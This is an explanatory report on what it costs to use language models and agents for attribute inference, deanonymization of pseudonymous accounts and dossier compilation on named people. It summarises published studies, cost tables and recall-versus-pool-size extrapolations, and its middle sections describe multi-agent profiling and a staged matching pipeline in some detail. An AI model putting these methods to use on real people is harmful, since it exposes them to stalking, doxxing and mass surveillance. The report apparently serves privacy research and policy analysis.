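# When AI inference attacks become cheap enough to run on whole populations

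## What is an inference attack, and when does it reach a whole population?

An inference attack uses a computer model to analyze available data, such as forum posts, photographs, court records or purchase histories, and derive facts that a person has not disclosed. The attacker combines and interprets this data without breaking into anything. Researchers were running such attacks on databases in the 1990s, long before large language models, the systems behind chatbots, extended them to ordinary writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of that extension. It measured how well a model could infer a writer's traits from text supplied in the prompt, whereas earlier privacy research on language models had mostly looked for personal details that a model had memorized from its training text.

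### Traits, names and dossiers

A hypothetical user of a sailing forum posts as "tidewrack". Over four years she has mentioned that she works nights on a ward, that the last ferry leaves too early for concerts, that a bad knee has kept her out of the local half-marathon twice, and that her class watched the Challenger launch in 1986. She has never stated her name, town, age or job.

Attribute inference is an inference attack that guesses a person's traits. An attacker who runs a model on tidewrack's posts might infer that she is a nurse of about fifty who lives on an island and has a knee injury. Any of these guesses could be wrong (she may be a hospital porter, for example), and the attacker still does not know who she is.

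Deanonymization links an anonymous account or record to a named person, or to another account. In this example, the attacker might compare the inferred traits with hospital newsletters and old race results and arrive at the name Joan Pelletier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps, profiling the unknown person and then matching the profile to a known identity. Attribute inference is therefore the first step. An attacker can also start with a known person and look for their hidden account, as a stalker might to find a victim's pseudonym, or link two pseudonyms without learning a name.

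To compile a dossier, an AI agent starts from a person's name and gathers information about them from many sources into a report. An agent is a model that works through many steps, such as web searches, without supervision. For Pelletier, it might find a property record, the minutes of a planning hearing and her father's obituary, which lists her siblings. If the attacker has already linked her to tidewrack, the report also includes the knee and the night shifts.

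### Practical obscurity

All the facts in Pelletier's dossier were already available to anyone. She had privacy because nobody would spend a day compiling them. This protection is called practical obscurity, which is privacy that rests on the effort needed to find and combine facts, whether or not any of them is secret.

The phrase comes from *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it from the government's argument. A CBS News correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal history of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state crime commission had tied to organized crime. The FBI held such records on more than 24 million people. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in events already on the public record. The Court disagreed, finding "a vast difference" between records scattered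 across courthouses and police stations and one computerized summary. It reasoned in part that the government would have had no reason to pay to compile and index the files if their contents were freely available. The ruling interpreted a disclosure statute and created no constitutional right, but its explanation of why a compilation harms privacy more than its separate pieces applies equally to a dossier.

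*On the Right to Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2026) defines obscurity as the protection that exists when personal information is difficult for some people to obtain or correctly interpret. The qualifier "some people" matters in a forecast because the same fact can be obscure to a neighbor and plain to an intelligence agency. A 2013 essay from Stanford CIS, a law school research center, acknowledges that competent and determined searchers will always find the information, but argues that the effort required deters less committed ones.

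Collecting information about people became cheap before interpreting it did. In a December 2023 essay on his site Schneier on Security, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom she met and what she bought, while one hired to spy listens to her conversations and reports what people said. Phones, payment cards and apps made it nearly free to collect the first kind of report on everyone at once. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the conversations and interpret them. Schneier expected AI to remove that limit, since a model can summarize a long meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic.

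Lermen and colleagues estimate that identifying one account could take a human investigator hours. If each takes two hours, identifying 270 million people would take 540 million hours, a year's work for 270,000 full-time investigators. No organization assigns that many people to reading forum posts, so investigators reserved the method for important targets.

People came to rely on the limit without thinking about it. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, a 2026 episode of the Complex Systems podcast, the finance and software writer Patrick McKenzie recalls that communications staff scripted executives closely for television but let them talk freely on podcasts, because they assumed nobody listens to minute forty-eight. Those recordings still exist, and transcribing them now costs close to nothing.

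### Few facts identify a person

Even before language models, the matching half of deanonymization was easy in the right conditions. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Many hospital data files, which states shared or sold with the names removed, included the same last three fields, so anyone with both files could match the records and link names to diagnoses. Cambridge had 54,805 voters and about 365,000 possible combinations of the three fields, so two voters rarely shared one. Using 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that the combination of all three was probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million.

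Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63% instead. Even a unique record doesn't identify anyone until someone matches it to a second table that includes names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that Sweeney's team tried this on volunteers who had given their DNA data to a research project. About 579 had supplied all three fields, and the team named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct.

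People can also be identified by their tastes. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied film ratings that Netflix had published, without names, for about 480,000 subscribers. They assumed an attacker knew a few films a subscriber had rated and roughly when. Their program scored every record against those facts, giving rarely rated films more weight, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the runner-up. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even with two of the eight wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. The method works because almost no two people share a long list of unpopular films. They also tested it on a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, and found two of them in the Netflix data. From one of those records they guessed the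 subscriber's politics and religion, which is attribute inference without a language model.

Movements are even more distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with each person's location known only to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people. It measured how uniqueness falls as a dataset grows to a million people and modeled the curve beyond that. Its mathematical lower bound was only 22%, so the true figure for a whole country is uncertain. Even the bound is far above the 1% of unique records estimated by critics, who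 had argued that people would no longer stand out in a dataset the size of a country.

All of these attacks needed structured data, meaning tables in which each column holds the same kind of fact. A program can compare one birth date with another. It could not compare tidewrack's complaint about the ferry with a line in a hospital newsletter, because neither has a column called "lives on an island". Somebody had to read both and see the connection. Lermen and colleagues say pseudonymous accounts survived two decades of alarming results about databases because an attacker needed either tidy tables or a skilled investigator. A language model can put loose text into a comparable form and then judge the most likely matches. It uses the same clues a good investigator would, and differs mainly in that it finds them more cheaply.

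### Tokens, prices and error rates

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. They bill images in tokens too. They quote prices per million tokens and usually charge more for what the model writes than for what it reads. If tidewrack has written 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens, a model can read her entire history for four cents at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

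The unit cost of an attack is the full cost of attacking one person, including data, web searches and checking as well as the model. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for an agent that searched the web. Comparing prices over time requires care, because the newest model may cost more than last year's even as last year's quality gets cheaper. The fixed-capability price measures the cost of a fixed level of quality, as the lowest price at which a model of that quality can be used.

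An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Its user pays for computers and electricity instead of tokens. No provider sees the requests, so none can refuse them or close the account.

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of identifiable people the attacker correctly names. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 accounts, and the available data could identify the owners of 500. The attack correctly names 300 of those owners and makes no guess for the other 200. It also names the wrong owner for 25 of the 500 accounts that have no possible match. Recall is 300 out of 500, or 60%. Precision is 300 out of 325, or about 92%.

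If the available data could identify the owners of only 50 of the 1,000, the same attack, with the same success and error rates, would find 30 of them and wrongly name owners for about 48 of the others. Recall would still be 60%, but precision would drop to 39%. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about their own tests, most of which guaranteed that every account had a true match among the candidates. An attacker searching a whole population has no such guarantee, so precision can be much lower than it was on a favorable sample.

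### Population scale and the feasibility threshold

A pass is one run of an attack over everyone in a chosen population. Population scale here means one pass over all US adults, about 270 million people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population*, released in January 2026, put the number of residents aged 18 and over at 269,763,509 on July 1, 2025, out of a total population of 341,784,857. A pass makes about 270 million attempts but will not produce that many useful results, because some adults have written almost nothing online and others have several accounts.

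Continuous monitoring requires repeated passes over the population. At $1 per person, one pass costs $270 million, and a full pass every day for a year costs about $99 billion. An attacker who keeps the earlier results can spend far less by reading only what is new. Even a single pass can cover many years, because, as Schneier on Security points out, stored data lets the watcher look backward in time. For example, one pass in 2026 can cover everything a person has posted since 2006.

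The feasibility threshold is the point at which the yearly cost of an attack falls below what a given actor could plausibly spend on it. The yearly cost is the unit cost times the number of people times the number of passes per year. For one pass a year over 270 million adults, an actor with $50 million reaches the threshold when the unit cost falls below about 18 cents. An actor with $1 billion reaches it at about $3.70. Population-scale attacks therefore become feasible at different times for different actors, and an actor targeting only one city or profession reaches the threshold much earlier.

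An attack that crosses the threshold is affordable, but it may not be effective or lawful. A pass that names 100 million people at 90% precision gives ten million of them the wrong name, an error rate that is tolerable for an advertiser but not for a prosecutor. Whether an attack is lawful does not always depend on whether the facts are secret. The FBI could withhold Medico's rap sheet even though a reporter was free to compile the same list by visiting every courthouse.

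Even an affordable, effective and lawful method does not always come into use. Adoption lag, the time between when an actor can afford a technology and when it uses it routinely, can be long. McKenzie says on Complex Systems that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity from banks each year and that almost nobody reads them. At ten minutes a report, about 330 full-time staff could read them all, which a government could have paid for long before language models existed.

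## What does it cost to profile one person?

Researchers have profiled people for well under a dollar each in some cases and about $100 each in others, and a cheap enough model brings the lower figure below a cent. Profiling 270 million adults would cost $2.7 million at a cent each and $27 billion at $100 each. Most of the difference comes from what the attacker has at the start. Someone who already has a person's posts pays only for a model to read them. Someone who has just a name pays for an agent to search, open pages, rule out people with the same name and sometimes buy records.

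### Reading text the attacker already has

For their 2023 study, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded whatever they could work out about eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it had been, and could use a search engine for the hardest ones. Nine models then guessed the same traits from the same comments, without the names of the forums they came from.

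The best model's first guess matched the study's answer about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Anonymization software gave little protection because it removes names and places but leaves in local slang and habits.

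The authors spent about 112 hours reading the 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each. They report that the models did the work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. At that speed, the models would take about 28 minutes to get through all 520.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The comments came from 381 forums that the researchers had picked as likely to contain personal details. Even so, they could label only 1,184 traits, about 2.3 of the eight per profile. They could tell the sex of 311 people but the income of only 53, and they rated nearly three quarters of the labels 1 or 2 for difficulty. So 85% accuracy means the model recovered most of what a careful reader could also see. Because the labels came from the researchers and not from the Reddit users, a mistake shared by reader and model counted as a success.

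The profiles were also short, at about 11 comments each. An active account has hundreds of comments, most of them about nothing personal, and a model that reads them all at once misses a good deal. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work among four agents, an arrangement based on how police profile offenders. Its system, AutoProfiler, goes through an account ten posts at a time until none remain. A Strategist decides the next step, a Retriever fetches posts, an Extractor infers traits with evidence and a confidence score for each, and a Summarizer merges the new guesses into the profile and removes duplicates and contradictions.

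Du and colleagues measured the cost on Twitter accounts, which averaged 123 tweets. They first used software to mask names, places, organizations and numbers in the tweets. GPT-4 then had to name the owner of each verified account from the inferred traits alone. It succeeded for 72% of accounts at $0.23 each with only the Extractor agent, and for 92% at $0.59 and about 30 seconds each with all four agents. They estimate that a person would need about an hour, so they claim the agents are 120 times as fast. They also claim the agents cost a fiftieth as much, which implies paying that person about $30.

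Naming the account owner was easier in this test than it would be for most people, because the accounts belonged to public figures and GPT-4 could draw on what it had memorized about them. Accuracy on individual traits is a better guide to ordinary accounts. It was 88% for academic researchers and 90% for PhD students, based on hand checks against homepages and professional profiles. Both groups write more formally and explicitly than most people on Twitter, so these figures may still be somewhat high.

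Very little of the $0.59 pays for reading tweets. An average account holds about 2,600 words, or 3,400 tokens, but the system read about 91,000 tokens and wrote 9,000. The tweets are less than 4% of the input, and the rest is overhead, such as instructions repeated for every batch and messages between agents. The cost therefore depends more on the number of steps than on the length of the text. The Reddit accounts in the same study averaged 857 posts and comments, seven times as many items. At the same price per item, profiling one would cost about $4.

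Those are GPT-4 prices, about $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, judging by the token counts and the total. At $1 per million for both, the same work on a Twitter account costs 10 cents. *The second half of harness design* (2026) gives $0.07 per million tokens as the October 2024 price of a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT. At that price the work costs 0.7 cents.

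Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, identified 60% of the account owners when it did only the Extractor's job and 86% when it filled all four roles. GPT-4 identified 72% when it did only the Extractor's job. An attacker can therefore make up for a cheaper, weaker model by running it more times, which suits someone who pays almost nothing per token.

The extra steps help strong models as well. On a benchmark of 300 invented users with known traits, Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with the single-request method that Staab and colleagues had used, running GPT-4 in both. Accuracy rose from 74% to 95% on occupation and from 69% to 81% on age. Accuracy on sex was already high with one request, so it rose only from 92.8% to 93.7%. When they replaced a tenth of each user's comments with someone else's, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on every trait.

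AutoProfiler also collects far more than a fixed list of eight traits. On 250 Reddit accounts, it inferred an average of 86 attributes per person, more than half of them on sensitive subjects such as health, money, relationships or secrets. Two of the authors checked a random 1,000 inferences and agreed with every one that the system had scored 4 or 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the total. Because the Reddit users were anonymous, the two could only check whether the posts supported each inference. The sample was also limited to very active users, and the method finds little about people who seldom post.

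People who shared sensitive details tended to hold back identifying ones, which limits how well a trait profile alone can identify them. But for the ten most identifiable accounts, LinkedIn's ordinary search filters narrowed the candidates to fewer than five each, and in one case to a single person.

### Attacks with less to go on

A model can also infer traits from much less text. For *The Neighborhood*, a 2026 conference paper, Yu, Símon and Wilson recruited more than 250 people to try what looked like a new social network, where bots played all the other users. Participants wrote posts, liked other posts and filled in a profile. The whole study, including surveys, took them 18 minutes on average. The researchers then revealed what they were testing and, with each person's permission, had GPT-4o infer traits from the session. The guesses were accurate even for many people who described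 themselves as protective of their data, and were more accurate for people who had done more on the site.

A preliminary test in the same study shows how much accuracy depends on the amount of text. From one Reddit post, GPT-4o identified the writer's gender correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It picked the right one of five age bands only 41% of the time. An older and much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on several thousand labeled posts, reached 66% on age. An attacker who wants one trait from millions of short texts might therefore do better with a small specialized model than a general one, and the small model costs very little to run.

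An attacker can profile people from the ads they see, without any text they wrote. ADM+S, an Australian research center, describes a 2026 study of more than 435,000 Facebook ads seen by 891 Australians, or about 490 ads each. Language models inferred the viewers' traits from the ads about as well as human analysts did, and sometimes better, while being more than 200 times cheaper and 50 times faster. Ads from short browsing sessions were enough. This probably worked because advertisers had already selected the viewers by those traits, so the ads each person saw reflected them.

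These multiples (100, 50 and 200 times cheaper) are a poor guide to which attack costs least, because each compares a model with a different amount of human work. Staab's team spent 13 minutes on a profile of 11 comments, including scoring time that an attacker would skip, while Du's team assumed an hour. Dollars and tokens per person can be compared across attacks.

Photographs also cost little to read. An image usually takes from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, so at $1 per million tokens a model can describe a thousand photographs for between 30 cents and a few dollars. Identifying the person in a photograph requires an index of faces with names attached, which few actors own. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, has one. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina, September 2026) reported that Clearview was testing a tool that starts from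 a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social accounts. With such a tool, a dossier can start from a single photograph instead of a name, and most of the expense is in the index and the searches.

### Searching for everything about a named person

An agent that has to find its own material costs far more than a model that reads a folder of posts. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compiled dossiers on consenting volunteers from public online sources, starting from a name and enough extra detail to tell the person from others with the same name. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that these sources included social networks, public registers, photographs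 and commercial databases, among them services that search old data leaks. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems.

To find out what the same work costs by hand, the team hired three professional private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family ties, romantic relationships and home addresses. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. After about four hours on a case, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the price. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78% and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had solved.

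Each additional correct answer costs much more than the earlier ones. Each volunteer was the subject of about 12.6 questions, so a score of 55% is roughly seven correct answers. At that score, each correct answer cost about $41 from the investigators and $2.30 from the agent. Raising the agent's cost from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers, at nearly $19 each. An attacker who wants only the easy facts about a person can stop early and pay much less than a thorough investigation costs.

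The test was small, with seven targets and 88 questions. Sampling error alone is about ten points either way on a score of 55%, and more if some volunteers were easier to research than others. The rules also put the investigators at a disadvantage by barring them from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or consulting some offline records, as they would on a normal case. The result supports the narrower claim that online research of this kind now costs many times less when done by an agent than by a professional, even one with access to AI tools.

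In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% of them found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to discover, and the median reader counted 11 surprising findings. 27% saw potential for serious harm if the contents got out.

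The agent inferred some facts that did not appear in any single source. It used separate traces to work out when one volunteer's relationships took place and found that two had overlapped, which exposed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden. It worked out a home address from a family's e-mail domain, which abbreviated the street and house number. It also identified a colonel as a volunteer's father, although neither had ever written publicly about the relationship. Relatives and acquaintances had left some of the clues, so the volunteers could not have prevented these findings by watching what they posted.

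The median volunteer estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, prices the 30 hours at about $2,200, using the investigators' rate. That would make the dossier about 22 times cheaper than human work, close to the ratio of 18 in the contest. This estimate is weaker evidence than the contest, because the volunteers were guessing how long a job would take that most of them had presumably never done.

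### Errors and decoys

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. These figures are consistent because each dossier makes so many claims. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false one, and a 12,800-word dossier can easily contain more than 115 claims.

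Some of the agent's errors were harmless, such as mistaking a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements people assessed could have done significant harm. At those rates, a dossier of 200 claims would contain six false ones, with close to an even chance or better that at least one is damaging. A reader would have no easy way to tell a damaging claim from the 190 or so true ones.

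The team also tried to mislead the agent. With one volunteer's help, they planted false details online that they could later remove. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgments, changed the birth year and home town on a social media account, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared these details with other sources and noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be lightly disguising their details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, or $5 on a $100 dossier. One volunteer is too few to settle whether decoys work, and someone who planted many more over several years might do better, but these took some effort to plant and added almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

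### What each price buys

The prices so far are for unchecked results, and human checking would raise them a lot. Reading a 12,800-word dossier at an ordinary pace takes about 50 minutes, or $60 at the investigators' hourly rate, before anyone verifies its claims. The gap is larger for cheaper attacks, since one minute of an investigator's time costs $1.20, twice the cost of profiling a whole account with AutoProfiler. An attacker who profiles many people will therefore have a model check the results or accept the errors, and use human reviewers only for the few cases that matter most.

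The dossier agent's totals include model use, searches and data services. This matters for forecasts because data sellers' fees may not fall when token prices do. Tokens are the only expense in the cheaper attacks below, because the attacker already has the text. Du and colleagues collected their text through the platforms' official interfaces, and the $0.59 figure excludes any access charges. In the table, "estimate" marks a figure calculated by applying a stated token price to a measured or assumed amount of text, or by extending a measured cost to a longer account. The table includes the deanonymization agent of Lermen and colleagues for comparison.

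| Cost per person | What it buys | What the money pays for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents | One reading of 40,000 tokens, about the length of tidewrack's posts over four years | Model use only, at $0.07 per million tokens | Estimate, with the price from *The second half of harness design* |
| 0.7 cents | A four-agent trait profile from about 120 tweets, with a model weaker than GPT-4 | Model use only, at $0.07 per million tokens | Estimate, with token counts from Du and colleagues |
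| 10 cents | The same four-agent profile with a better model | Model use only, at $1 per million tokens | Estimate, with token counts from Du and colleagues |
| $0.23 | A one-agent profile by GPT-4, enough to name 72% of public figures | Model use only | Du and colleagues |
| $0.59 | A four-agent profile by GPT-4, enough to name 92% of public figures | Model use only | Du and colleagues |
| $1 to $4 | An attempt to link an anonymous account to a name | Model use and web searches | Lermen and colleagues |
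| About $4 | A four-agent profile by GPT-4 from about 860 Reddit posts and comments | Model use only | Estimate from Du and colleagues |
| $16 | Right answers to 55% of about 13 intrusive questions on a named person | Model use, searches and data services in one sum | Paleka and colleagues, as Antipov reports |
| $70 | Right answers to 78% of the same questions | Model use, searches and data services in one sum | Paleka and colleagues, as Antipov reports |
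| About $100 | A dossier of 12,800 words and 12 photographs, with about 3% of its claims false | Model use, searches and data services in one sum | Paleka and colleagues, as 爱范儿 and Antipov report |

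## What does it cost to find the person behind an anonymous account?

An AI agent that searches the open web can try to name the owner of an anonymous account for $1 to $4. An attacker who already holds a large collection of profiles can probably do it for a few cents per account. Many attempts produce no name, and some produce the wrong one, especially when few of the accounts have a match.

### Searching the open web

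Lermen and colleagues tested both methods. For the web search, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose real names they knew. They used a model to strip names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles, then had an agent look for each person online. The agent correctly identified 67% of them at 90% precision, which means about 226 right names, 25 wrong ones and 87 accounts for which it gave no name. At $1 to $4 per attempt, each right name cost $1.50 to $6. The $100 dossiers in the previous section cost far more because that agent kept searching after it had identified the person.

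The agent did worse when people's posts contained less it could search for. Of 36 Reddit users who had asked for comments on their résumés, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, and gave no name for 26. Many of them had written about software work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project that a search could find. Of 25 academics on Reddit, it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. With groups this small, one or two different results would noticeably change the success rates.

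The hardest test used real anonymous people. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, with the names removed. The agent took minutes per interview. It identified 9 of 33 scientists, apparently misidentified 2 and gave no name for 22. Nobody outside Anthropic has the list of real names, so the researchers checked the matches by hand. In a blog post, Lermen and colleagues divide the same nine by all 125 scientists in the collection, which lowers the rate from 27% to 7%. The lower figure is a better estimate of the success rate for an attacker who tries to identify everyone.

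In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews. After a first pass and a second look at some unclear cases, their agent confidently named a person for 72 of them. They repeated the search up to four times for each and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs. That left 42 names, about six in ten, and a variant of the attack added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4% of all interviews. The check took at most 288 extra runs, which add less than a quarter to the cost of the first pass, but it can't catch an agent that names the same wrong person every time.

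*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports a similar price for a different kind of data, phone locations. The researchers simulated three weeks of locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. An agent then tried to name each volunteer from the locations and public web pages, which took 17 minutes and $2.24 per person on average. The researchers' own manual search found that public sources could identify 25 of the volunteers. The agent correctly named 18 of those, so the 43 attempts cost $5.35 per correct name. It also gave a name for one of the 16 volunteers whom public sources could not identify.

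Newer models may have cut the price well below a dollar. Wen and Li also generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so they could check whether a model named the right person. The five best of 15 model configurations, two of them running open-weight models, named 47% to 48% of these people. One of the five, OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, read about 61,000 tokens and wrote 1,700 per attempt. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Terra at $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, so an attempt cost about 14 cents plus search fees. With reasoning switched off, an attempt cost about 4 cents and Terra still named 39%.

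An attacker can also discard most of the bad guesses at no extra cost. Wen and Li had each model label its confidence in its guesses. When they counted only the guesses labeled high or very high, precision for the six strongest search-enabled configurations rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. Results also varied by profession. Averaged over all models, confident and correct guesses covered 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's institution, field and publications are indexed online and together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

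### Cheap steps before expensive ones

An agent starts every search from scratch, but an attacker who already has two collections of profiles can match them in bulk. Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage pipeline for this and tested whether it could search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and find those belonging to 987 people with known LinkedIn profiles.

In the first stage, Extract, a model condenses each person's posts into a short biographical summary. In the Search stage, software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing two lists takes only simple arithmetic, so the software can compare a LinkedIn profile with all 89,000 accounts and keep the 100 closest. In the Reason stage, a cheap model reads those 100 summaries and picks the most likely match, or none. A stronger model then examines that match and gives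 it a confidence score. In the Calibrate stage, the attacker sets a cutoff and ignores every match that scores below it. A higher cutoff improves precision but lowers recall. Each step resembles ordinary summarizing or ranking, which is one reason the researchers doubt that AI providers could block the attack.

The test involved 88 million possible pairs. The cheap model saw fewer than 100,000 of them, and the strong model saw at most 987.

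As a rough estimate, suppose each summary is 500 tokens long. The attacker uses Terra as the strong model and Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, as the cheap one. At $0.20 per million tokens read, Luna reads 100 summaries for 1 cent. Terra reads the final pair and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for 1.4 cents, bringing the total to about 2.4 cents per target. If Terra read all 89,000 summaries instead, the reading alone would cost $89 per target.

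Writing the summaries is the larger expense. If each forum user has written as much as tidewrack, about 40,000 tokens, Luna can summarize all 89,000 histories for roughly $770. The attacker pays this once, which adds 78 cents per target for 987 targets and 8 cents per target for 10,000. The pipeline therefore suits attackers with many targets, and the agent suits those with few. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has the posts, and collecting them may be the hardest part.

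### What each stage adds

The table gives recall for the Hacker News test and a second test on Reddit. In the Reddit test, the researchers split each of 5,000 users' histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and looked for each user's later part among 10,000 candidates. As a baseline, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method to both tasks.

| Method | Hacker News, 90% precision | Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit, 90% precision | Reddit, 99% precision |
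|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and Search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With Reason added | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With a tournament to rank the matches | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Embeddings produce good shortlists but are poor at showing whether the top candidate is the right one, so the Search stage alone finds a quarter of the Hacker News accounts at 90% precision and almost none at 99%. Adding the Reason stage doubles the share found at 90% precision and increases the share found at 99% tenfold.

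Paying for more reasoning from the strong model helped only at 99% precision, the strictest setting. With low reasoning effort, the Hacker News attack reached 55.0% recall at 90% precision, about the same as with high effort, but only 36.0% at 99%. An attacker who can tolerate one wrong name in ten therefore has no reason to pay for high effort. The 99% figures are also less stable, because a recall of 45% means about 445 right names and only four or five wrong ones, so a few more mistakes can change the result a lot. In the pool-size experiments, recall at the same precision was 33%.

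On Reddit, a better way of ranking proposed matches helped more than a better way of choosing them. The researchers had a small model compare matches two at a time and judge which looked more plausible, in a tournament that paired matches with similar ratings. This took about 37,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would have taken 12.5 million. The method works only for an attacker with thousands of targets, since a single match has nothing to be compared with.

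The weakest results came from a test that tried to link people's posts using only their opinions about films. It covered 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. Recall in matching the two sets of posts was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. On average, these users had mentioned only 2.5 films in both places, and nearly half had mentioned just one. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for the 241 people who had mentioned ten or more. The amount a person has posted can therefore matter more than the attacker's budget.

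The abstract of the paper's version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, draws the same conclusions and gives no figures that would change these.

### How recall falls as the pool grows

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues reran the Hacker News test with pools of six sizes. At 90% precision, recall was 90% with 10 candidates, 82% with 100, 68% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000, 59% with 30,000 and 55% with 89,000. They then fitted a straight line to these results on a logarithmic scale, where N is the number of candidates:

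Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in the candidate pool. If this trend continues, recall would be 45% at 1 million candidates and 27% at 100 million. The same extrapolation for embedding search alone gives 12% at 1 million and zero at 10 million. A similar extrapolation for the Reddit test gives about 35% at 1 million, which the researchers call a coarse estimate with large margins of error.

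Flyingpenguin's blog post *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* objects that the line extends three orders of magnitude past the data. Denser pools hold more near-matches, which could confuse the Reason stage in ways that don't show up in a small pool. The post counts four fitted points where the study lists six, but the objection doesn't depend on the count. Refitting the line to only the four largest pools gives 35% at 100 million instead of 27%, so the choice of points matters less than the assumption that the line stays straight.

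*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) uses 476 measured examples to compare ways of predicting how the share of people a technique identifies changes with group size. Straight lines on a logarithmic scale, exponential curves and polynomials all produced large errors. The paper's own formula has two parameters, one for how much identifying information the data carries and one for how unevenly people are spread across it. In one example, a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The formula predicts 21% for a group of 10,000, while a straight line through the same two points on a logarithmic scale predicts 61%.

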